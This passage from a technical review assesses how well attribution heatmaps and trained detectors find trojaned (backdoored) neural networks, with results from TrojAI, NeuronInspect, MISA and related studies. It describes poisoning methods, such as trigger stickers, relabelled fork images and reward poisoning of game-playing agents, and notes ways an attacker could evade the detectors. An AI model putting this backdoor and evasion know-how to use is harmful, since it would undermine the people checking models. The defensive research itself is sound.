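| Noisy training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Changed textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojan | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
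| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected only one trojaned model, which is almost no evidence that it works. Even if trojans had no effect on the heatmaps, a trojaned model would have the highest of the 18 scores (12 normal, six trojaned) a third of the time. Guided backpropagation detected four, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 tries, so it probably picked up a real difference. But its result was unstable. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated the test with two other versions of the distance, it detected one trojaned model and then five. Grad-CAM detected three each time.

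Caricatures did best, scoring five or six out of six depending on the distance. This suggests that a trojan's effect on clean images is easier to see in the network's internal features than in a heatmap.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy and warn against concluding much from a success, so the failures are more informative. Real models differ in architecture and training settings as well as in seed, which would make normal heatmaps vary more and an odd one harder to spot. Half of the trojaned models were also trained on data in which 30% to 50% of the images were poisoned, far more than an attacker needs.

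Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the methods could identify which images make an anomalous model behave abnormally. They call this localization, although it picks out whole images rather than regions within them. For each model they took 40 normal images and 40 abnormal ones, such as images with the trigger, and measured how well the anomaly score separated the two groups. For trojans, the four attribution methods had AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00, while Caricatures ranged from 0.37 to 0.93 depending on the layer and the model. The attribution methods also did fairly well on blurred faces, at 0.76 to 0.87, but ranged from 0.42 to 0.85 for printed class numbers and from 0.40 to 0.81 for missing classes. With so few images, an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from guessing, and over half of all the results fell in that range.

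The heatmaps may contribute little to the near-perfect figures for trojans. Each heatmap explains the class its model predicts. On a triggered image, the trojaned model predicts the target class and the normal models mostly predict the true one, so their heatmaps look different. An auditor with 12 normal models could find most of these images by comparing the predictions. The attribution methods might have done worse with printed class numbers because all the models may predict the same class when the number is correct.

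### People who judge models by their heatmaps

An auditor with no normal models for comparison has to judge the heatmaps by eye. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied how well this works for three kinds of bug, which occur in the training data, the model's weights or the inputs it receives during use. They tested four examples: a misleading background, mislabelled training images, weights reset by accident, and inputs unlike the training data.

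The misleading background is the closest of the four to a trojan. The researchers placed every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network labeled empty skies "bird" and empty forests "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

They compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with two masks, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The first mask marks the whole background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad (SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad) scored below 0.08. The second mask weights the background by a heatmap of the background alone, so the scores partly measure each method's agreement with itself. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against this mask, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, despite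 its low score on the first. Most of the methods did respond to the background, though less well than the second set of scores suggests.

Results for the other faults were worse. A training image's heatmap looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right or wrong label (similarities of 0.73 to 0.99). Poisoning usually relabels training images too, although a poisoned image also contains a trigger that might change the heatmap. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the researchers reset the network's upper layers, so these methods could miss a trojan that depends on those layers.

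Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

A normal model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. A model trained on mislabelled images received 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly cited its wrong predictions, not its heatmaps, as their reason for rejecting it. They also relied on predictions to reject models with reset weights and models shown unfamiliar breeds. The model that used the background received 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it.

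Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on predictions because they could recognize dog breeds themselves, and might behave differently in an unfamiliar task. The finding is still discouraging for trojan detection, because a trojaned model classifies clean images about as well as a normal one. An auditor would therefore lose the evidence these participants used most. She would have only the heatmaps, which did not fully convince participants even when they showed that a network was using bamboo.

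### Signals the user has not been told about

In the background experiment, the researchers knew what the heatmaps should highlight. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case of a user who doesn't know. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as a hospital's tag on the X-rays of one group of patients.

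The researchers created such links in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to training images of one class without changing the labels, much as in clean-label poisoning. They counted a model as dependent on the signal only if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class. That percentage is equivalent to the attack success rate, so the dependent models were effectively trojaned, though without malicious intent.

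The table gives the average similarities for the tag in dog photographs.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent model's heatmap of a tagged image, with a mask of the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal model's heatmap of a tagged image, with a mask of the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dependent and normal models' heatmaps of an untagged image, with each other | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

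The heatmaps match the tag's mask almost as well for the normal model (second row) as for the dependent model (first row), although the normal model does not use the tag. For the plain gradient, the normal model's score is higher. The heatmaps seem to have responded largely to how conspicuous the tag was. Xu and colleagues saw little response from a clean network, but they used Grad-CAM, which this experiment did not include. On hand X-rays, the dependent model's heatmaps did match the tag better than the normal model's, at 0.65 to 0.81 against 0.46 to 0.61. An auditor who sees a tag highlighted in a heatmap still cannot conclude that the model relies on it.

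The third row represents an auditor who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not notice the fault, but their results are not enough to establish this. On their scale, similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, so most of the methods gave visibly different heatmaps for the two models. Two normal models trained from different seeds might differ just as much, so the comparison needs the difference between normal models as a baseline, which Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score includes.

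Blur was the one signal that none of the attribution methods reliably showed a model was using, even when the researchers knew about the blur and tested images that contained it. The blur was confined to the background, so there was a definite region to highlight. A trigger that alters the whole image has no such region, so a heatmap would be even less likely to reveal it.

The stronger evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants learned in advance that the model might depend on a spurious signal. All of them saw the model's predictions, and some also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of the most influential training images, or the output of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

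| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, not warned | Dependent model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Dependent model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Heatmaps made people somewhat less willing to recommend the model that depended on the tag, with a median rating of 3 compared with 4 for predictions alone. A rating of 3 is not a rejection, and a warning did not lower it further. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model, and users must think of the tag before they can test for it with TCAV.

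Both studies used small faults in image classifiers and a handful of attribution methods. There seem to be no studies from 2025 or 2026 that repeat these experiments or show people heatmaps of trojaned models.

### Traces that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) respond to the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues by arguing that a person may overlook information in a heatmap. They first show that the study's similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, an ideal heatmap method scored 0.991 on the comparison of untagged images, and one that produced only random noise scored 0.996.

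They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that depended on the artifact and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on integrated-gradients heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps of the remaining 60.

On simple computer-generated scenes of 3D shapes, the classifier identified the networks that depended on the artifact with 98.7% to 100% accuracy. It did about as well on images that lacked the artifact and came from unrelated classes, although the researchers could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps. On a dataset of flat shapes, accuracy was 72% to 83% overall and 59% to 69% on the images from unrelated classes.

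This is good evidence that a hidden dependence can alter the heatmaps of clean images, but weaker evidence that an auditor could use the alteration, because the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same artifact. The artifact was unknown only in that nobody pointed to it in the heatmap. Detectors that learn from many trojaned models also need known examples, and the TrojAI entries show how well they can perform with such training.

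### The argument from absent data

Casper and colleagues object that a tool tied to a dataset cannot find a trigger missing from that dataset. This objection is conclusive when the aim is to see the trigger, because even a better attribution method could not reveal a yellow square in a photograph that doesn't contain one.

The attribution method determines whether heatmaps of clean data can reveal that a trojan exists. If a trojaned network and a clean one give the same outputs on an image and on every partly covered copy of it, their occlusion maps are identical. Gradient methods also use the slope of the output, which can differ even when two networks agree on the image. Results from Cardozo and colleagues, and some from Denain and Steinhardt, show that such differences occur. But an auditor could conclude from them only that the model is unusual. She would not know whether it has a trojan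 or a harmless peculiarity, or what the trigger is.

The auditor also has to choose which class to explain. Adebayo and colleagues note that attribution can confirm that a model depends on a signal only if the heatmap explains the class that the signal points to. On a triggered image this is the predicted class, but on a clean image it is usually one the model did not predict. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes for 50 clean images would take 50,000 heatmaps.

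Ordinary data sometimes contain the trigger, particularly when it is a natural object. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one training image in 1,500 to make forks trigger the label "cicada". If forks are equally common in the auditor's data, a random sample of 50 images has a 3% chance of including one. ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000 images would contain about 33. At the trojan's success rate of 30.8%, the network would label about ten of them "cicada".

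The auditor could find these ten images without a heatmap. Suppose the network misclassifies a quarter of the validation images, 12,500 in all. If these errors are spread evenly, each class receives 12 or 13 of them, and "cicada" receives about ten more. If she sorts the errors by predicted class and looks at the images labeled "cicada", she will see a fork in nearly half of them. Heatmaps could help her confirm that the fork was responsible and not the plate beneath it, but she would have to look at the same images either way. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which attribution did worse than an analysis of example images.

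Inspecting errors requires correct labels, and it cannot help if the person looking does not see what the images have in common. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five. They had heard beforehand what triggers typically look like, but they did no better than chance on any of three datasets. The participants had no heatmaps, so the test does not show whether a good one would have helped.

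### Ranking and clustering heatmaps

Misclassifications also don't reveal the backdoor when the auditor has the poisoned training set. The network has learned the attacker's labels and reproduces them, so a poisoned speed-limit sign counts as correctly classified. Heatmaps could help here, because the network assigns the label to poisoned images for a different reason than it does to clean images of the same class.

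Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, turned this idea into an automatic test. They put a 3 × 3 pixel yellow-green sticker on German 50 km/h speed limit signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h. They computed a heatmap for every training image labelled 80 km/h, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They divided the heatmaps into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Their distance measure ignored shifts and rotations, so heatmaps for stickers in different places still counted as similar.

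They mainly compared against Activation Clustering, which instead divides the images by a hidden layer's activations. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in every case below.

| Poisoned share of the class | Poisoned images caught, heatmaps | Clean images wrongly flagged, heatmaps | Poisoned images caught, activations | Clean images wrongly flagged, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
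| 15% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.06% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 46.0% |

The results at 5% and above are the clearest evidence that heatmaps can pick out suspicious examples when the trigger is unknown. The heatmaps only had to differ consistently from those of clean signs, even if they outlined the sticker imperfectly. But their advantage over activations may depend on the task. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), which introduced the activation method, reports nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, and 100% on stop signs with 15% poisoned.

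Both methods failed at a 2% poisoning rate. K-means divides the images into groups that are as compact as possible, and when very few images are poisoned, splitting the clean images in two can produce more compact groups than separating out the poisoned ones. It then flags almost half of the clean images and misses every poisoned one.

The percentages are shares of one class, and a trojan that poisons little of the whole dataset can still poison much of its target class. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, roughly 1,300 per class. Relabelling one image in 1,500 adds about 850 pictures of forks to the cicada class, and these make up about 40% of the enlarged class. That is far above the 2% at which clustering failed for stickers, and somewhat above 33%, the largest share in the table. Clustering has not been tested on forks, which vary in shape and size. Schulth and colleagues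 also assume that the defender already knows which class is suspect.

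## Detecting trojaned models from attributions on clean inputs

The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained on heatmaps needed dozens of known examples. TrojAI gave competitors hundreds of labelled networks, and some competitors trained detectors on attributions. These detectors feed the attributions into a classifier as measurements, so nobody has to judge by eye whether they look suspicious.

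### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to methods for removing trojans. The programme ran in rounds, and Reese and colleagues count 24 that dealt with detection. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used language models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware classifiers.

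In a typical round, competitors received a training set of models labelled clean or trojaned and submitted their detectors as software. The test team ran every submission on one hidden set of models and the best submissions on a second hidden set as well, and published scores on a leaderboard. Detectors also had a time limit, which was ten minutes per model in one object-detection round.

Early rounds used cross-entropy. If $p_n$ is the detector's probability that model $n$ is trojaned, and $y_n$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the score over $N$ models is

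$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big[y_n \ln p_n + (1-y_n)\ln(1-p_n)\big]$$

Lower cross-entropy is better. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every model scores 0.69, and the target was half of that, 0.345. A detector that classifies nine in ten models correctly scores 0.47 and misses the target if it assigns 99% probability to each of its answers, but scores 0.33 and passes if it assigns 90%. The AUC is the same either way because the ranking of the models does not change.

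Sikka and colleagues designed their detector for a defender who has the model's weights and a few clean, labelled images, but no training data or triggered inputs. The defender also doesn't know the trigger, the source classes or the target class. Competitors could have more than this while developing a method. For example, Reese and colleagues describe a defence for rejecting triggered inputs that learned from up to 20 triggered images per training model in a 2022 round.

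### The counterfactual-attribution detector, step by step

Sikka and colleagues worked at SRI International, a non-profit research institute that led one of the competing teams. Their detector attributes the output to neurons rather than pixels, using those in the penultimate layer, the last one before the network computes its class scores.

1. The detector runs a set $\mathcal{X}$ of clean images through the model. For each class $k$ and each neuron $i$, it averages the neuron's attribution over the images:

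$$\alpha_k(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \text{Attr}_k(x, i)$$

2. It ranks the neurons by this average. For most images $k$ is not the class the model predicts, which makes these counterfactual attributions.
3. It excites the neurons in order of rank, setting each to twice the largest activation found anywhere in the layer. As it excites more of them, it records the model's accuracy on the clean images, which gives an accuracy curve for class $k$.
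4. It repeats the process for every class, since any of them could be the target.
5. A trained classifier reads all the curves and gives a probability that the model is trojaned.

Suppose the true class leads class $k$ by 30 points on a typical image, and an excited neuron has an activation of 20. In a trojaned model, the top-ranked neuron's weight for class $k$ might exceed its weight for the true class by 2. Exciting that neuron raises class $k$ by about 40 points relative to the true class, which changes the prediction. In a clean model, the same total difference might be spread across ten neurons, at 0.2 each. Each neuron then adds only about 4 points, so the detector has to excite eight of them to change the prediction. If there are five equally common classes, accuracy eventually falls to 20% in both models, but it does so after far fewer neurons are excited in the trojaned one. It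 stops at 20% because images of class $k$ are still classified correctly.

Sikka and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled models because a simpler rule did not generalize across models with different architectures and numbers of classes. That rule, they report, was to raise an alarm if the steepest curve of any class was steep enough. The classifier first converts each curve into a list of numbers, using either a small convolutional network or a transformer. For each position in the list, it then keeps the largest value across all the classes, so neither the order nor the number of classes matters. The final probability is an average over five copies trained from different random seeds.

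### Ghost neurons and the concentration argument

Sikka and colleagues call the neurons that encode the trigger "ghost neurons" because they reveal the trigger when it is absent from the input. For the detector to work, these neurons must be few, or the curve would not drop sharply, and they must receive high attributions for the target class on clean images, or the detector would not rank them near the top.

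The second claim is a strong one. If the last layer is linear and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients and gradient times activation both assign neuron $i$ the attribution $w_{ki} z_i$ for the raw score of class $k$, where $w_{ki}$ is the neuron's weight for that class and $z_i$ is its activation. A neuron that stays inactive until the trigger appears has $z_i = 0$ on clean images, so it gets no attribution however large its weight, and the detector would excite it near the end, if at all.

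Sikka and colleagues argue that ghost neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one kind of pattern, here the trigger and ordinary features of real objects. In one trojaned model, they found that the neurons with high attributions on triggered images also had high attributions on clean ones. Heatmaps for one such neuron highlighted both the trigger and other parts of the images. These examples make the claim believable but don't show how often it holds. An attacker who controls training could try to keep the trigger's neurons inactive on clean images, but the paper does not test this.

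For the claim that ghost neurons are few, Sikka and colleagues give a theorem. It deals with two classes, $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, and takes the last layer's weights $w$ as the attributions. Suppose that training allows for the worst possible change of up to $\delta$ in every neuron's activation. The expected update to one weight is then

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[g'(\cdot)\,\big(c\,z_i - \text{sgn}(w_i)\,\delta\big)\big]$$

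where $g'$ is the slope of the loss and is never negative. Take a positive weight, with $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. If the neuron's activation is 2, the inner bracket is 1.5 and the weight grows. If the activation is 0.2, the bracket is −0.3 and the weight shrinks towards zero. Over many updates, training discards neurons that respond weakly and leaves the score depending on a few strong ones.

But this derivation applies to any group of neurons, including those that recognize an ordinary speed-limit sign, so it also predicts concentrated weights in a robustly trained clean model. The detector works only if the trigger depends on fewer neurons than an ordinary class does. That is plausible for a coloured polygon, which is a much simpler pattern than a traffic sign, but the theorem does not prove it. The derivation also holds the activations fixed while the weights change, and ordinary data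 poisoning does not train against worst-case changes.

TrojAI's Round 3 offers a rough check because its models had adversarial training, which is close to the training the theorem describes. If such training concentrated triggers more than ordinary classes, detection should have been easier in Round 3 than in Round 2. The detector's AUC was 0.72 in Round 3 and 0.75 in Round 2. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of the predicted improvement.

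### Results on four sets of models

Sikka and colleagues tested the detector on the first three TrojAI rounds, whose models classify artificial traffic signs, and on Triggered-MNIST, a set of 810 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Half the models in each set contained trojans. The table gives mean AUCs over five random splits, each with 80% of the models for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. It also includes results for Cassandra, a rival detector that searches for a noise pattern that makes each model misclassify clean images, then trains a classifier on those patterns.

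| Set of models | What varies | Integrated gradients, transformer | Integrated gradients, convolutional | Gradient × activation, transformer | Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered-MNIST (810) | 3 small architectures, local triggers | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Round 1 (1,000) | 3 architectures, 5 classes, polygons | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Round 2 (1,104) | 23 architectures, 5 to 25 classes, polygons and filters, some conditional triggers | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
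| Round 3 (1,008) | As Round 2, with adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Each test set had only about 80 to 110 models, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table are not informative. The drop from Round 1 to Round 2 is large enough to trust, and it is the most important result for a defender because the range of models in Round 2 is closer to what she might download.

The clearest advantage over Cassandra is in Round 2, but Sikka and colleagues had to write their own version of Cassandra and replaced its usual attack with a faster one, so the original might have done better. Reese and colleagues report that the best trigger-inversion entries also reached AUCs above 0.9 on Rounds 2 and 3.

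The two attribution methods perform almost identically except in Round 3, where gradient times activation did worse. Sikka and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes simple attribution methods less effective. But the two methods would give the same values if the last layer were linear and the detector computed attributions for raw class scores. The gap may mean that it used probabilities instead, or it may partly be noise. A comparison with a ranking based only on the weights would have been more useful. Without it, we cannot tell how much the attributions add to the information already in the last layer. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* found that unusual final-layer weights were enough to identify polygon trojans.

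Sikka and colleagues ran the convolutional version on subsets of Round 2 to study the effect of the attacker's choices. The detector did worse on filters than on polygons, and worse on triggers limited to one or two source classes than on those that applied to all classes. Its AUCs for one, two and all source classes ranged from 0.55 to 0.95 and averaged 0.71, close to the 0.73 for the whole round. The overall figure therefore seems to combine very good detection of unconditional trojans with near-chance detection of the most selective ones.

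The detector's difficulty with selective trojans may come from its use of the last layer. Exciting a neuron there raises the target class's score on every image. If a trigger must work only on wolves, the network has to combine "wolf" and "trigger" in an earlier layer and pass on the result. The neuron that carries this result would probably be mostly inactive on clean images, so it would get a low attribution. This explanation is consistent with the figures, but nobody seems to have examined the neurons of such models to check.

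The AUC also varied with the poisoning rate and the architecture. It was 0.78 for models with a poisoning rate of at least 0.29 and 0.62 for those below it. In Round 1, it ranged from 0.86 for DenseNet121 models to 0.95 for InceptionV3. The attacker controls all of these factors and can make this detector much less useful by poisoning less data and limiting the trojan to one source class, though the attack might then succeed less often.

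### NeuronInspect: comparing the classes within one model

An auditor without a collection of models labelled as clean or trojaned can still compare the classes within a single model. If one class is the target of a trojan, its attributions may differ from those of the other classes. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) uses this difference to detect the trojan and identify its target class from clean images.

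NeuronInspect computes a heatmap for every class on each clean image, using a version of the plain gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. The plain gradient suits this purpose because it can respond to a trigger that is absent from the image. Grad-CAM's bright spots depend on activations instead, which may explain why Xu and colleagues saw so little in its heatmaps of clean images. Discarding negative signals may be a weakness, because it makes NeuronInspect's heatmaps similar to those of guided backpropagation, which hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues reset a network's upper layers.

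The method reduces the heatmaps $M$ for each class to three numbers:

$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i,j} |M_{ij}|, \qquad f_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j} |(\nabla^2 M)_{ij}|, \qquad f_{\text{persistent}} = \lVert T(M_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(M_k)\rVert_1$$

The first measure is the map's total brightness, which should be low if the map marks only a small trigger. The second adds up the size of the brightness changes between neighboring pixels, and a compact region scores lower than scattered dots. The third converts the maps from different images to black and white, using a threshold $T$, and combines them with exclusive-or ($\oplus$). With two maps, it counts the pixels marked in only one, so it is low when both mark the same area. With more maps, it counts the pixels marked in an odd number of them, so it makes sense as a measure of persistence only when the number of images is even.

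NeuronInspect adds the three numbers with fixed weights and looks for a class with an unusually low total. It calculates an index for each class by dividing how far its total lies below the median by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the totals from their median. It flags a class as a trojan's target if the index is above 2. For example, if five classes have totals of 23, 22, 21, 20 and 10, the median is 21 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the last class has an index of 11.

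On handwritten digits, four trojaned models had indices between 3.64 and 6.67, and a clean model had 1.77. On German traffic signs, Huang and colleagues tested two trigger patterns in two positions at five sizes. All 20 trojaned models had indices between 3.04 and 4.03, and the method identified the correct target class each time. The clean model had an index of 1.34. The method also narrowly detected a faint trigger spread over the whole image, with an index of 2.24. Checking all 43 traffic-sign classes took 54 seconds.

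These results are good for a method that needs no labelled models, but one clean model per dataset is far too few to measure false alarms. If the totals for 43 classes followed a normal distribution, and an index of 2 meant two standard deviations, a clean model would have at least one class beyond the limit about 63% of the time. The clean traffic-sign model had none, but with only one such model, we can't tell whether this was luck or the totals vary less than assumed.

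The weights are another problem, because an auditor who has never seen a trojaned model for her task has no obvious way to choose them. Huang and colleagues used 0.1, 1 and 1 for digits and 1, 1 and 10 for traffic signs. The result depends on combining the three measures well. On one traffic-sign model, the combined score had an index of 4.03 and flagged only the target class. Brightness and smoothness by themselves detected nothing, and persistence by itself flagged the target but also wrongly flagged two other classes.

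### Game-playing agents and malware classifiers

Attribution methods scored highest in TrojAI on models that do not classify photographs. Two rounds in 2023 used reinforcement-learning agents, which learn to choose actions by collecting rewards. *TrojDRL* (2019) showed how an attacker can plant a trojan in such an agent. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the agent's training observations and changes the corresponding rewards, so the agent learns to misbehave when it sees the trigger. This works even if the attacker cannot alter the agent's actions directly. Defences designed for classifiers did not work on these agents.

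In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built a detector on the idea that a trojaned agent evaluates its situation differently from a normal one even when the trigger is absent. The TrojAI agents had to cross a simulated world that contained lava. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a normal agent's attributions count against stepping into the lava, while a trojaned agent's do not.

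The detector collects clean observations from the agent's world and computes the Jacobian for each, which is the table of all the gradients of the outputs with respect to the inputs:

$$J(s) = \left(\frac{\partial \ell_a(s)}{\partial s_i},\; \frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s_i}\right) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and input } i$$

Here $s$ is the observation, $\ell_a$ is the agent's score for action $a$, and $V$ is the agent's estimate of its expected reward. With 100 inputs and four actions, each observation gives 500 numbers. The detector adds measures of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions, then passes everything to a classifier trained on agents known to be clean or trojaned. The order of the observations does not affect the result.

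Reese and colleagues report that their detector reached an AUC of 99% in the first round. In the second, which randomized the lava world, it reached 98% without any tuning. Their table of scores by round gives SRI 1.00 for both rounds. They don't explain the difference, which could come from rounding or a later submission.

These scores are much better than those for image classifiers, possibly in part because the task is easier. All the agents had learned the same kind of game, so inputs and actions had the same meaning for every agent. The image rounds covered as many as 23 architectures and different numbers of classes. Acharya and colleagues say that the method also works on new environments and modified architectures. The randomized lava world supports this, although it is still the same kind of game.

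A similar advantage may have helped in a round on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. A team at Boston University computed attributions for clean and trojaned models and trained a second classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart. Reese and colleagues give the basic attribution as

$$\text{att}(x, y) = x \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(y, f(x))$$

which is gradient times input, but with the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ in place of the class score. A feature that supports class $y$ lowers the loss, so its sign is reversed. This would mislead a person reading a heatmap, but a trained classifier can adapt to it. The team also used integrated gradients.

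The pipeline reached an AUC of "up to 0.99", so its typical results may have been lower. Reese and colleagues only outline the pipeline and don't say whether all the inputs were clean. Malware classifiers usually take a fixed list of measurements of a file, where each position always has the same meaning. If this classifier did, a trigger would affect the same positions in every file, which is much easier to learn than a patch that could be anywhere in a photograph.

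Reese and colleagues say that results depend heavily on the baseline, especially with integrated gradients. They also say the approach may not apply to object detection or image segmentation, where triggers usually don't cause clear anomalies in the attributions. An object detector makes many predictions for each image, so there is no single output to explain. To improve the method, Reese and colleagues suggest using attributions from several layers and baselines that adapt to the input.

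### Rejecting inputs with abnormal attributions

A defender can also use clean inputs to learn what normal attributions look like, and so recognize triggered inputs. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the term misattribution for an attribution that does not fit the clean pattern. Its method screens individual inputs while the network is in use and does not determine whether the model is trojaned.

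MISA first trains a one-class support vector machine on attributions from clean images to learn the boundary of normal examples. When a new input's attributions fall outside this boundary, MISA keeps the features whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean. It pastes these features into 100 clean images from other classes and rejects the input if at least half of the predictions change to the class the model predicted for the input.

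This is essentially SentiNet's paste test, but MISA can also apply it inside the network. If MISA finds no trigger in the pixels, it attributes the output to the activations of the first internal layer and pastes those activations into the clean images' activations. It repeats this layer by layer until it finds a trigger or runs out of layers. The table shows how much the internal layers helped, averaged over trojaned models for digits, clothing, small everyday images and traffic signs.

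| Trigger | Caught, pixels | Caught, internal layers | Clean images rejected, pixels | Clean images rejected, internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% | 2.9% | 12.1% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% | 1.6% | 13.4% |
| Noise over the image | 85.4% | 89.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% |
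| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| Smooth pattern over the image | 0% | 98.8% | 0% | 9.3% |

The filter results are the best evidence so far that attribution can handle a trigger that isn't confined to one part of the image. Pasting a few pixels of a filtered image into another image doesn't transfer the trigger, but a small group of activations inside the network may represent the filter, and Kiourti and colleagues could transfer these to another image. In tests on 23 traffic-sign models, the method detected 98.9% of triggered images using activations from layer 12, but only 0.2% using those from layer 20.

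Overall, MISA had an AUC of 96%. It was far more sensitive than STRIP, an earlier method that blends the input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For traffic signs with fixed triggers, MISA caught 99.3% of triggered images, compared with 26.2% for STRIP. But MISA also rejected 18.7% of the clean signs, while STRIP rejected almost none. If one input in 1,000 contains a trigger, a system with a 15% false-alarm rate rejects about 150 clean inputs for every triggered one, which would be hard to accept in a car. MISA also took 93 to 290 milliseconds per image, about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

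The paste test seems to contribute more to detection than the search for misattributions. Kiourti and colleagues made the support vector machine very sensitive, and by itself it flagged about 70% of clean images. When they removed it and ran the paste test on every input, the method still caught 99.4% of triggered images on the 23 traffic-sign models, compared with 97.8% for the full method. False alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. The search for misattributions therefore helps mainly by excluding some clean images that might fail the paste test.

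The attribution method also affects detection. On one traffic-sign model with a square trigger, MISA caught all triggered images, while a version that used Grad-CAM and no support vector machine caught 70.7%. Removing the support vector machine normally increases the number of triggers caught, so Grad-CAM's coarse maps probably caused the drop.

### Why these detectors can work where heatmaps fail

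Most failures of heatmaps concern what they show a person, but a classifier trained on attributions can use any consistent difference between trojaned and clean models, even one that makes no visual sense. Integrated gradients did not beat an edge detector at marking patches in the benchmark by Casper and colleagues, but it helped separate trojaned from clean models in Round 1, with an AUC of 0.89.

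The detectors also remove the need to choose which class to explain. NeuronInspect and the counterfactual detector go through every class automatically, and the Jacobian already includes every action.

Two of these methods also use attributions only as a first step. Sikka and colleagues use them to choose which neurons to excite, and Kiourti and colleagues use them to choose which features to paste. Both methods then take their evidence from the network's response, so errors in the attributions matter less. SentiNet and the evolutionary filter could work with rough heatmaps for the same reason.

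Detection is still harder with only clean inputs, however. MISA caught 94% of images with an Instagram filter when it could examine the filtered images. The counterfactual detector, which had only clean images, reached an AUC of 0.65 for filters. The networks and tasks differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is what we would expect if most of the trigger's trace appears only when the trigger is present.

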